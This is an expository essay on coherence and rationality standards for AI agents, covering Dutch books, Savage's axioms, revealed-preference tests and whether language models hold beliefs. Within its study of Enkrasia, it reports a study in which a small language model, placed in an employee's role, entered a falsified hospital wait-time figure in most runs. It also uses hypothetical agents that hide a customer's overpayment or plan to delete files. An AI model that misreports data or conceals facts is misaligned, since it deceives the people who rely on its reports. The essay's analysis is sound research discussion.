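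Andrews turns the theorem into a measure of how incoherent an agent is. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in event i, and let 1ᵢ equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent stakes bᵢ on each event, with a positive number for buying a ticket from the agent and a negative number for selling one. The sure loss per unit staked is

L is the largest profit Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ) that the opponent can guarantee with stakes satisfying |b₁| + |b₂| + … ≤ 1.

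In the weather example, the opponent does best by selling half a ticket on each event. Its profit is

−½(1 − 0.6) − ½(0 − 0.5) = 0.05 if it rains,

−½(0 − 0.6) − ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.05 if it doesn't.

So L = 0.05, which is the earlier loss of 0.10 spread over two tickets. An onlooker with the coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 differs from the agent by only 0.05 on each, and so expects to earn at most 0.05 per unit bet at the agent's prices. No other stakes can guarantee more than this, because a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. The same reasoning gives L a meaning independent of betting, as the furthest any single credence has to move if the agent makes itself coherent with the smallest possible changes.

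### What a sure loss shows about the agent

The agent could refuse to buy the tickets. It could also meet a bookmaker who buys both tickets from it for 1.10, guaranteeing it a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this reverse case a "Czech Book", and that he answers it by letting agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would then also sell at those prices and make the same profit.

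Frank Ramsey, who mentioned the Dutch book in passing in the 1920s, gave a reason to care about incoherence even if nobody ever offers the bets. He wrote that an incoherent agent's choices would depend on how the options were presented. The two weather tickets together are a promise of 1 unit, but the agent values that promise at 1 when it is offered whole and at 1.10 when it is split into two tickets.

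Ramsey's reading is more convincing, but it still assumes that two bets are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus. This person might gladly risk 2 dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both. Theorists can avoid the problem by counting payoffs in utility instead of dollars, but then they must assume much of decision theory before the argument starts. According to the encyclopedia, incoherence is a real defect in how the agent evaluates things if those assumptions hold.

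Another defence of coherence appeals to accuracy instead of bets. It measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If it rains, the agent's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, while 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.61 and 0.605. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in either case, and for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

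Both defences leave a problem about logic. Coherence in the strict sense requires credence 1 in every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved. Someone who knows only that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction may sensibly have a credence of 0.5 in it, but a bookmaker who knows the answer can then offer them bets on which they are sure to lose money. Someone who guessed 1 and happened to be right would avoid the loss, but it would be strange to call them more rational. It is fairer to test an agent on events whose logical relations it can be expected to see. Andrews proposes building these events from a small list of possible states, such as the combinations of rain and sun in Boston and New York.

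### Changing credences over time

An agent with coherent credences on Monday and different coherent credences on Tuesday may have learned something or may have changed its mind for no reason. The usual rule for telling these apart is conditionalization. When an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given E:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Suppose the coding agent is about to run a test. It has a credence of 0.5 that the test will fail, and 0.4 that the test will fail because of a fault in the parser. Its credence in a parser fault, given a failure, is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But the agent plans to raise its credence in a parser fault only to 0.6 if the test fails. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three tickets beforehand, each at a price that is fair by its current credences:

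| Ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 if the test fails and the parser is at fault | 0.40 |
| 0.80 if the test passes | 0.40 |
| 0.20 if the test fails | 0.10 |

The agent has paid 0.90. If the test passes, the agent gets 0.80. If the test fails, the agent gets 0.20 from the last ticket and sells the first one back for 0.60, a price it now considers fair, for a total of 0.80. It loses 0.10 either way. The philosopher David Lewis devised this scheme, and Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a version in which the agent is certain to lose two cents.

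The scheme works only if the bookmaker knows in advance which way the agent will depart from the rule. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookmaker therefore cannot use it against an agent with no plan. So the argument counts against a policy of departing from conditionalization, but not against an agent that departs from it once without having planned to. J. Dmitri Gallow adds, in a 2019 abstract listed on PhilArchive, that the theorems behind such arguments rest on substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might receive.

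A sure loss across time is also weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss at one moment. The encyclopedia describes a person who is nearly certain that she ate spaghetti last night. She expects to have forgotten this in a year, and because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, she expects her credence that she ate it on that date to be 0.1 by then. A bookmaker can use the difference between her current credence and her expected one to guarantee her a loss. Yet she would be foolish to lower her credence today because she will forget, and so would a software agent that knows it will lose its early notes.

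### Savage's theorem

Dutch book arguments take the agent's credences as given and check them. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive credences and utilities together, starting from nothing but preferences. His agent ranks acts. An act leads to a different consequence in each possible state of the world, such as "carry an umbrella" in rain and in sun, and nobody attaches probabilities to the states. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, list the axioms that matter when each act has finitely many consequences:

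- *Ordering.* The agent ranks all acts completely and transitively.
- *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same consequence when some event happens, putting a different shared consequence in its place does not change how the agent ranks them.
- *Monotonicity.* Improving an act's consequence on some event improves the act, unless the agent treats the event as having no chance of happening.
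- *Independence of beliefs from tastes.* An agent that would rather stake a prize on A than on B does so whatever the prize is.
- *Nontriviality.* The agent prefers some consequence to another.
- *Event continuity.* If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act on any one of them leaves the preference as it was.

Savage proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms, over a rich enough collection of events, ranks acts by subjective expected utility. That is, there are a probability P and a utility u such that the agent weakly prefers one act to another exactly when the first act's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. An act's expected utility is the sum P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + …, where xᵢ is the act's consequence if Eᵢ happens. In Savage's construction, P is unique, and u is unique apart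 from its zero point and unit.

An agent's credences can be derived from its preferences between bets. Suppose it can win the same prize by betting either on rain or on a number drawn from 1 to 100 falling in some range, and that it cares only how many numbers are in the range, not which ones. If it prefers the bet on rain to a bet on 59 numbers, and prefers a bet on 61 numbers to the bet on rain, its credence in rain lies between 0.59 and 0.61. Drawing from a larger set of numbers allows a more precise estimate.

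Most of the disputes about the four axioms also apply to Savage's standard. It requires completeness, and its sure-thing principle serves the same purpose as substitution, so the usual Allais choices violate that principle too. Event continuity requires infinitely many states, which no experiment can provide. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace event continuity with two weaker conditions and also cover some cases with finitely many states.

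### Choices that fit more than one set of beliefs

Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Take an agent with a credence of 0.5 in some event, to whom money is worth twice as much if the event happens. It values a bet that pays x if the event happens and y if it doesn't at

0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × y = x + 0.5y.

A second agent has a credence of 2/3 in the event, and money is worth the same to it either way. It values the bet at

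(2/3)x + (1/3)y = (2/3)(x + 0.5y).

The second value is always two thirds of the first, so the agents rank all such bets identically. Each will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and up to 1/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. These prices add up to 1, so the first agent isn't vulnerable to a Dutch book, even though its prices differ from its credences. Comparing the event with a numbered draw doesn't reveal the first agent's credence either. The agent values a chance p of winning 1 in an independent draw at p(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.5p, which equals the value of the ticket on the event when p is 2/3.

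The first agent also satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and his theorem assigns it a credence of 2/3. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* attributes the problem to the unstated assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this, so infinitely many probability measures fit the same preferences. The blog post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives another example. April gives research on AI alignment a 10% chance of working and thinks success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn gives it a 0.001% chance and thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. For both, the expected value of the research is equal to that of saving 1 billion lives, so they fund the same projects.

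Some agents of this kind violate Savage's axioms. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will cure or kill her. He gives each result a probability of 0.5. If she lives, he will value x dollars at x, but if she dies he will become cautious and value them at √x. He can choose between two bets with the same prize. The first pays if the operation fails, and the second pays if it succeeds and he also wins an independent draw with a one-in-five chance. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the second. With a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he takes the first. His choices violate the axiom that beliefs are independent of tastes, yet his beliefs never change and nothing about him seems irrational. Baccelli concludes that the measuring method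 needs this axiom to work, but that rationality doesn't require it.

The ambiguity matters in practice. A coding agent that ships a patch without testing it may have been overconfident, or it may have cared little about breaking the build. Its developer would want to correct these faults in different ways, but the decision to ship doesn't show which one the agent has. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations the agent could never select. The developer can also ask the agent what it believes. This is easy with a language model, but the answer may not report a belief.

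### The joint test of Echenique and Saito

An agent can have coherent credences and orderly preferences but fail to combine them when it chooses. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito 2015) gives a test for this that uses a finite list of purchases. The agent has a budget to spend on claims, each of which pays 1 unit of money in one state and nothing in the others. The tester varies the prices and the budget and records what the agent buys each time.

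Their condition applies to pairs of payouts from these purchases, with the first payout in each pair larger than the second. The tester chooses the pairs so that each state and each purchase appears as often among the first payouts as among the second. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the first claim by the price of the second, then multiplies the results. The product must never exceed 1. Echenique and Saito prove that purchases meet this condition if and only if some credences, all above zero, and some utility function for a risk-averse agent would produce them. The states must be balanced because nobody can observe the credences. Balancing makes each state's credence cancel out of the product, so only the prices remain.

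Two purchases are enough to fail:

| Purchase | Price of rain claim | Price of dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The agent chose the larger payout on rain in the first purchase and on dry weather in the second. The product of the price ratios is (2/1) × (2/1) = 4, which is above 1. Each time, the agent bought more of the claim that cost twice as much. For a risk-averse agent, the first purchase makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

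Testing the agent's beliefs and choices separately would have missed this. If we asked the agent for its credences, it might answer 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent. Its purchases also pass the economist Sydney Afriat's standard test for consistency with maximizing some utility function over bundles of claims. The agent bought the second bundle for 50 when it could have bought the first for 4, so it prefers the second. But on the first occasion the second bundle would have cost 40 and the agent's budget was 5, so the two purchases don't conflict.

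Human subjects show a similar pattern. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran such tests on students in a laboratory and on a general sample of Americans. Most people's choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function. They bought less of what became more expensive, as subjective expected utility predicts, but they did not cut back enough to fit the theory. Allowing for people who plan for the worst of several probabilities did not explain any more of the choices.

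An agent with coherent beliefs can still fail the joint test, because the test assumes that money is worth the same in every state. Suppose the buyer in the table thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. In rain it badly needs 2 units for a taxi home and has little use for more, while in dry weather every extra unit is equally useful. With suitable utilities, both purchases are optimal. Echenique and Saito give a weaker condition that allows for such agents, and the two purchases satisfy it.

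Passing also doesn't show that an agent's choices match its stated beliefs, because the condition uses only purchases. An agent that always buys as though rain had a probability of 2/3 will pass even if it says 0.5 whenever anyone asks. To detect the mismatch, a tester has to include the stated credences in the calculation. The first purchase alone would then be inexplicable for a risk-averse agent that states 0.5, again assuming that money has the same value in either weather.

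### Tests and training penalties without labels

De Finetti's theorem and Echenique and Saito's are representation theorems, so an agent's answers satisfy the theorem's condition if and only if some credences, or some credences and utilities together, would produce those answers. Andrews argues that this makes such theorems unusually useful for evaluating AI systems. A benchmark that checks a few selected properties may miss a violation elsewhere in the same answers, whereas a model that passes a test based on a representation theorem meets every requirement that the theorem's standard of rationality places on those answers.

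The tester also doesn't need to know any right answers. A computer can generate thousands of weather events or budgets whose logical relations are known by construction. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, such as "weather forecaster", because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. He also suggests wording the same problem in several ways and counting conflicting answers against the model.

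To use the conditions in training, a developer needs a number that falls gradually as the model improves. The sure loss L is one such number. For the joint test, Andrews shrinks the larger payout in each pair by some fraction and ignores the pair if that payout is no longer larger. The penalty is the smallest fraction that makes the violation disappear. In the table, each larger payout is double the smaller one, so the penalty is 0.5. If the agent had bought 2 and 1.9 the first time, and 19 and 20 the second, the penalty would be only 0.05. Computers can calculate such penalties quickly, and a developer could add them to the usual training reward.

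These penalties are convenient because they don't require right answers, but, as Andrews acknowledges, this is also their weakness. Suppose it rains on 55% of days. A forecaster that always gives rain a probability of 1 and dry weather a probability of 0 is perfectly coherent, with L = 0. A forecaster that always gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.5 is incoherent, but its average squared error on rain is 0.25, against 0.45 for the coherent one. Training a model on the penalty alone would not discourage the worse forecast, so developers still need to score forecasts against what happens.

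An agent that starts out certain of something false can't correct the error by conditionalizing. If its credence in A is 1, its credence in A given any evidence it considered possible is also 1, so no such evidence will change its mind. An agent with more moderate starting credences can learn, but how fast it learns depends on those credences, and coherence allows almost any of them.

This view restricts the agent's aims no more than the four axioms do. A coding agent could still prefer broken builds, and accurate credences would make it better at producing them.

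## The view that choices must fit the agent's reasons and other attitudes

The four axioms and the conditions on credences all compare an agent's choices or answers with one another. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea that comparing choices is enough to reveal an inconsistency "essentially confused".

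### The guest who never takes the largest slice

Sen's best-known example is a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. If the plate holds a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If it also holds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one:

from {small, medium}: small;

from {small, medium, large}: medium.

If these choices show strict preferences, the guest prefers small to medium in one case and medium to small in the other, and no single ranking of the slices fits both. The guest also violates the common condition that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. Yet the guest follows a sensible rule, which is to have as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice.

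*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes the same pattern in a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but chooses the brownies on hearing that crème caramel is also available. Without some explanation, we would doubt that this diner is rational. In an example that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. This diner switches because the longer menu changes their beliefs about the steak, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good one.

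The guest and the two diners made choices with the same structure, and we judge them differently because of what we know about their aims and beliefs. Consistent choices can also conflict with the agent's aims. Another guest, who wants to be polite but grabs the largest slice every time, makes choices that fit a ranking by size.

Sen's claim is plausible because an action doesn't assert anything. Two statements can contradict each other whatever the speaker wants, but taking one slice of cake contradicts taking another only if we read each choice as a judgement about which slice is better. That reading requires some idea of what the person is trying to do, which we can't get from behaviour alone. The AI researchers Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that an agent's behaviour does not determine a unique combination of goals and planning method. Someone who always ends up with the largest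 slice may love cake and be good at getting it, or may hate cake and be bad at avoiding it.

### Broome on the description of outcomes

A defender of the axioms can answer that Sen's example describes the options badly. Taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is greedy, and taking it when a larger one remains is not. If we treat these as different outcomes, one ranking fits all the guest's choices:

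medium, with a larger slice left ≻ small ≻ medium, as the largest slice.

The same answer works for apparent violations of transitivity. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version of Sen's example with fruit. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the other choice is the big one. Ignoring politeness, the guest's preferences form a cycle:

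big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple.

One could instead accept the cycle and give up transitivity. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) recounts a dispute over this between Paul Anand and the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson compared preference to length, which we could not measure with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive. Anand preferred a comparison with sports teams, where a low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the top one. He thought the mistake was to assume that preferences can't change when options appear or disappear. Anand and the defenders of redescription agree that the guest is reasonable, but disagree about whether to revise the axiom or the list of outcomes.

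The philosopher John Broome saw that revising the list can go too far. Gustafsson's traveller, with the cycle home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, comes from Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, where he is called Maurice. He thinks staying home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Write H₁ for staying home instead of visiting Rome, H₂ for staying home instead of mountaineering, and R and M for the two trips. His ranking is then

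H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂,

which has no cycle.

We can remove any other cycle in the same way, by labelling each outcome with the option the agent turned down to get it. Choosing X over Y then becomes choosing "X instead of Y" over "Y instead of X". Each labelled outcome occurs in only one choice between two options. Transitivity applies only when two choices share an outcome, as X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z share Y, so no set of choices between pairs can violate it.

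Broome's remedy resembles Gustafsson's limit on redescription. It counts two outcomes as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one. Broome also considers allowing any description of outcomes, but requiring the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Suppose a difference in cowardice doesn't make a preference rational. Under the first rule, H₁ and H₂ are the same outcome, and Maurice's cycle comes back. Under the second, Maurice must be indifferent between H₁ and H₂, but his ranking and transitivity imply H₁ ≻ H₂, so he is still inconsistent.

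Either rule requires a judgement about reasons, which the textbook definition of a rational agent was meant to avoid. Broome argues that a defender of this definition must either accept every pattern of choice or admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves. The judgement can also be hard to make. Mamou takes Broome's rule to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying home are the same outcome, whereas Gustafsson lets the traveller care about cowardice. More information about Maurice's choices would not settle this disagreement.

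The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid the judgement by asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice would rather turn down Rome and stay home than go mountaineering (H₁ ≻ M), his cycle is rational, because the relation between the options matters to him. If he simply hadn't noticed the cycle, it is irrational. But no one could offer Maurice a real choice between H₁ and M, since H₁ is defined as staying home after turning down Rome. Dreier's test therefore relies on what Maurice says or imagines.

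Mamou objects that the test can miss a good explanation. Mauricette has the same cycle because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed home. She need not prefer H₁ to M, yet her preferences seem sensible. Dreier could extend the test to every outcome paired with every alternative, but Mamou thinks this asks too much of the agent. That is less of a problem for a language model, which can easily answer thousands of such questions, though the tester must trust its answers about choices it could never face. Dreier's test puts fewer limits on what the agent may want than Broome's rule does, but it still depends on more than the agent's choices.

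### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has a construction that takes redescription to its limit. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up these numbers over time. Over three steps, the agent's actual behaviour scores 3, and any departure from it scores at most 2. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes its utility perfectly, and so does a program that always picks the option labelled A. Each whole history counts as a separate outcome, just as each way of staying home did for Maurice, so the axioms exclude no behaviour.

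Shah concludes that coherence arguments alone cannot show that an advanced AI will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts accepts this, but doubts that becoming more coherent would make a system behave like the twitching robot, because AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

*A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that coherence is about utility "over some specific stuff". Suppose a delivery robot can move between any two of a kitchen, an office and a laboratory at each step, and only its final location has any value. The robot always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, this is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the other two rooms, and the same goes for the office and the laboratory. So unless all three rooms have the same value, staying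 put is a mistake from at least one of them.

The general theorem covers any policy that moves to A from one state and to B from another, even though both moves are available in each state. For this to be optimal, A and B must lead to equally valuable final states. If such ties connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when all of them are equally valuable. If the policy only has to come within a small amount of the best possible result, the values may differ slightly.

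The theorem assumes that the agent knows its current state and what each action will do. It also works only if the final state doesn't record the past. If the robot keeps a log of its movements, each final state contains a history, and a utility function over final states can again reward whatever the robot did. To apply the theorem, someone has to exclude the log from the final state. Broome would exclude it if it could not justify a preference. An engineer might exclude it because the training reward ignored it. That is often a reasonable guess, but a trained agent may care about something that its reward never measured.

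### Ends, means and intentions

Once we know what an agent is trying to do, we can ask whether its other attitudes fit that aim. Intentions matter here because an agent can prefer an outcome without having decided to bring it about. Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, explains how intentions are used in the belief-desire-intention architecture, a design for agents with limited time to think. Settling on an intention narrows the agent's search for ways to act, and the agent then has to balance keeping its commitments against reconsidering them.

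One requirement is that an agent intend the means it believes necessary for its ends. For example, an agent intends to release a new version of a program on Friday and believes this will work only if it converts the old database on Thursday, but it does not intend to convert the database. Its preferences may still satisfy all four axioms. It ranks a timely release above a late one, and ranks every lottery between them by the chance of a timely release. The axioms apply to these rankings, but the mistake is in the agent's plan. If it leaves the database alone on Thursday, a tester who sees only its choices can conclude that it prefers leaving databases alone, and will find no inconsistency.

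Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, holds that this requirement is strict but gives the agent no reason to take the means if the end isn't worth pursuing. The agent may also change its mind about the end. The requirement covers means but not foreseen side effects. In a reply to critics, Broome gives the example of someone who plans to visit Venice and expects to be pestered there to buy handbags, but doesn't have to intend to be pestered. Likewise, the release agent may know that the conversion will slow the company's website without intending to slow it. A utility function over outcomes does not record which features of an outcome the agent intended and which it merely accepted.

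Another requirement, which Broome calls Enkrasia, is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. Suppose a billing agent discovers that a customer has overpaid and concludes that, all things considered, it ought to tell the customer, but intends to say nothing. If it prefers silence to disclosure and ranks all lotteries by expected utility, it satisfies all four axioms even though it acts against its own judgement.

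In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for similar conflicts in small open language models. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and will help save her job if she reports an average emergency wait below 30 minutes, but the real average is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct picked the honest entry when asked what Dana should choose, but entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs when placed in her role. The model went against its judgement in about one in five of the scenarios the study selected for this comparison. However, it wrote out its reasoning before giving its judgement, whereas it acted by naming a single letter with no reasoning. It may therefore never have held the judgement and the conflicting intention at the same time, which is required for a violation of Enkrasia.

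The agent's intentions must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a scheduling agent intends to run project X on the only test server at noon and also intends to run project Y on it then, although it believes the server can run only one. It is indifferent between the projects and prefers either to leaving the server idle. Those preferences satisfy the axioms, but the agent cannot carry out its plan. *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (2019) builds a requirement of this kind into a logic for programming agents, following the philosopher Michael Bratman. It defines which intentions about the future are admissible for an agent, and uses that condition to define having such an intention.

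### Does coherence matter in itself?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny asked in 2005 what reason anyone has to satisfy coherence requirements. Suppose a coding agent intends to delete a user's files and believes it must run a certain command to do so. If coherence gave it a reason to run the command, merely deciding to do something harmful would give the agent a reason to do it.

Broome can answer that the requirement applies to the combination of attitudes. Philosophers distinguish two readings:

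*Wide scope:* rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

*Narrow scope:* if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, rationality requires you to intend the means.

On the wide-scope reading, the agent can comply by giving up its plan to delete the files. Fink reports in *The Property of Rationality* that Broome argues the choice of reading doesn't affect whether an agent is fully rational. An agent that intends the deletion but not the command violates the requirement on both readings. A test that checks only for full rationality therefore can't show which reading is right. But a developer who wants to repair the agent has to decide which attitude should change.

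The wide-scope answer does not resolve Kolodny's doubt. The coding agent has strong reasons not to delete the files. If it responded to those reasons, it would drop the plan and the incoherence would disappear, even if it did not care about coherence. On this view, incoherence is a sign that reasons do not support at least one of the agent's attitudes, and the reasons for and against each attitude explain how the agent should resolve the incoherence.

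The scheduling agent is a harder case for Kolodny. The two projects, X and Y, are equally good uses of the server, so the agent has enough reason to intend each. Each intention is fine alone, but holding both is clearly a defect. Kolodny could reply that once the agent has settled on X, intending Y is pointless. But this agent has settled on both, and it has no more reason to drop one than the other.

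Alex Worsnip, who defends coherence requirements, suggests that an agent has reason to leave incoherent combinations of attitudes out of consideration when it deliberates. This reason guides its deliberation without giving it a reason for any particular intention, so having a harmful plan does not justify the steps towards it. Worsnip also argues that attitudes are incoherent when part of having them is being disposed to revise one of them on seeing the conflict. If the scheduling agent noticed both noon bookings and had no tendency to cancel either, we might doubt that it really intended both.

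Coherence is harder to defend when the agent's evidence supports an incoherent combination of attitudes. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes a security agent that correctly infers from a program's code that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one usually contain mistakes, though it finds no particular error and is wrong in this case. The code supports the agent's belief, while the warning supports the judgement that the belief is unjustified. Some philosophers think the agent should give up the belief, others that it should give up the judgement, and others that it may keep both. Agolli reports that Worsnip gives coherence priority over responding to the evidence in a central class of such conflicts.

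Agolli thinks that forcing an AI agent's beliefs to follow its self-assessment can make the agent worse. For example, suppose the self-assessment is right about 90 of 100 conclusions, but rejects six that the agent's other processes keep, and five of those six are correct. A rule that withdraws every rejected conclusion would remove one mistake and five correct conclusions. Training the agent to make the two agree might only teach it to approve whatever it already believes. Agolli would rather use the conflict as a prompt to check the conclusion or delay acting on it. That fits Kolodny's idea that incoherence is a warning sign, but it also requires the agent to treat the conflict as something to resolve, as Worsnip would expect.

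### The case for judging choices alone

All these requirements presuppose that the agent has intentions and beliefs, and people disagree about how to establish that for a machine. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses of "rational". The deflationary sense applies to any system that does what it is supposed to do, while the representational sense requires behaviour to arise properly from internal states such as beliefs and desires. Before judging whether a system is rational in the representational sense, we have to show that it has such states and that norms of rationality apply to them. No such norm applies to a toaster, for example, so it is not irrational.

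We can begin testing an agent's choices without settling any of this. If a money pump works on a purchasing agent, the agent's owner can see the loss in the accounts, whatever is happening inside the agent. *A simple toy coherence theorem* adds that a system with some other kind of preference usually also has revealed preferences, meaning the preferences its choices show, and that coherence arguments still apply to those.

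Sen objects that the accounts don't show which differences between purchases matter. But the owner can decide that in advance. A company that buys printer paper might count only the item, the price and the delivery date, and treat any cycle among purchases described that way as a fault. The company's objectives then serve as the external standard that Sen asks for, and the company need not know the agent's objectives. However, the test no longer shows whether the agent is irrational, because the agent, like Sen's guest, may have a good reason that the company's list leaves out.

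Veit would accept this, because he denies that there is one true theory of rationality. He starts from the biologist Alex Kacelnik's observation that philosophers and psychologists mostly study reasoning, economists study the consistency of choices, and biologists study what maximizes reproductive success. In Veit's view, whether a model should include transitivity depends on what the model is for. For the paper company's audit, looking only at the agent's choices may be enough. The developer of the billing agent needs to know more, because the agent would stay silent whether it had missed the overpayment, had seen nothing wrong with keeping the money, or had judged that it ought to speak up but failed to.

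## Whether language models have beliefs and preferences to judge

Every explanation of the billing agent's silence presupposes that it has beliefs, judgements or intentions. If the language model inside it has none of these, its silence may be a fault in the product, but it isn't a failure of rationality.

### Irrational and arational systems

Hofweber and colleagues call a system irrational if it violates a norm of rationality that applies to it. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational in this sense. They call a system arational if no such norm applies to it, as with the toaster mentioned earlier. For a language model, they ask first whether it has states such as beliefs, then whether norms of coherence apply to those states, and then whether the model satisfies the norms. Counting the contradictions in a model's answers helps only with the third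 question, which arises only if the answer to the first two is yes.

These questions arise only for rationality in the representational sense. A developer can check whether a model is rational in the deflationary sense without asking whether it has beliefs.

### Truth as the standard for belief

We can learn from things that know nothing. A dictionary carries information about words, and tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but neither believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think it is too quick to conclude that language models have beliefs on the grounds that ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France and that to know something is to believe it.

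A believer needs internal states that represent the world. Hofweber and colleagues assume that language models have such states. Goldstein and Levinstein argue for this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, on the grounds that the models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. But representing the world is not enough for belief, since imagining does that too. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective just because it is false. Someone who only imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has, even if the belief improves their confidence in the kitchen.

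A base model is trained only to match its predictions to a body of text, so its internal states work properly if they help with prediction. If a simplified, false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, being false would not make it defective, so by this standard it would not be a belief. The case for requiring consistency also fails, because it relies on people learning from a world that contains no contradictions, and a base model learns from text that is full of them. The perfect text predictor described earlier, which gives a statement different probabilities in two languages, would therefore be arational.

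Later training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters reward true answers, the training selects internal states partly for how well they help produce true answers, and those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. Norms of coherence then apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true, and for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

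Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge one difficulty, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true. Raters may also reward brevity and elegance. A more serious difficulty is that the argument may also rule out beliefs in people. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, yet people have beliefs. If brain states can acquire truth as their standard because accurate ones help with survival, it is hard to see why a base model's states can't acquire it because accurate ones help with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues answer that truth is only a means for a base model, but truth was also only a means for natural selection.

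Even if the norms apply to a fine-tuned model, its contradictions are hard to interpret. They may show that the model is irrational, or that it learned its incoherent training text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by training a new model on partly synthetic text with a known amount of incoherence. They report that such a model's probabilities tracked the text's incoherence, and they take this as evidence that the norms have an effect. But one would expect the same result from a model that only copies its data.

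### Reading credences from the next token

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences apply to whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The tester asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the answers that assent to p, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(p). The answers that dissent, such as "no" and "never", give ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

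cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose p is the claim that a certain bridge opened before 1900, and the model's probabilities are as follows:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other assent | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| Other dissent | 0.03 |
| Anything else, such as a refusal to answer | 0.25 |

Then as(p) = 0.60 and ds(p) = 0.15, so the credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Dividing by the sum keeps refusals from lowering the credence. Counting only "yes" and "no" is usually easier and gives 0.50/0.62, or about 0.81.

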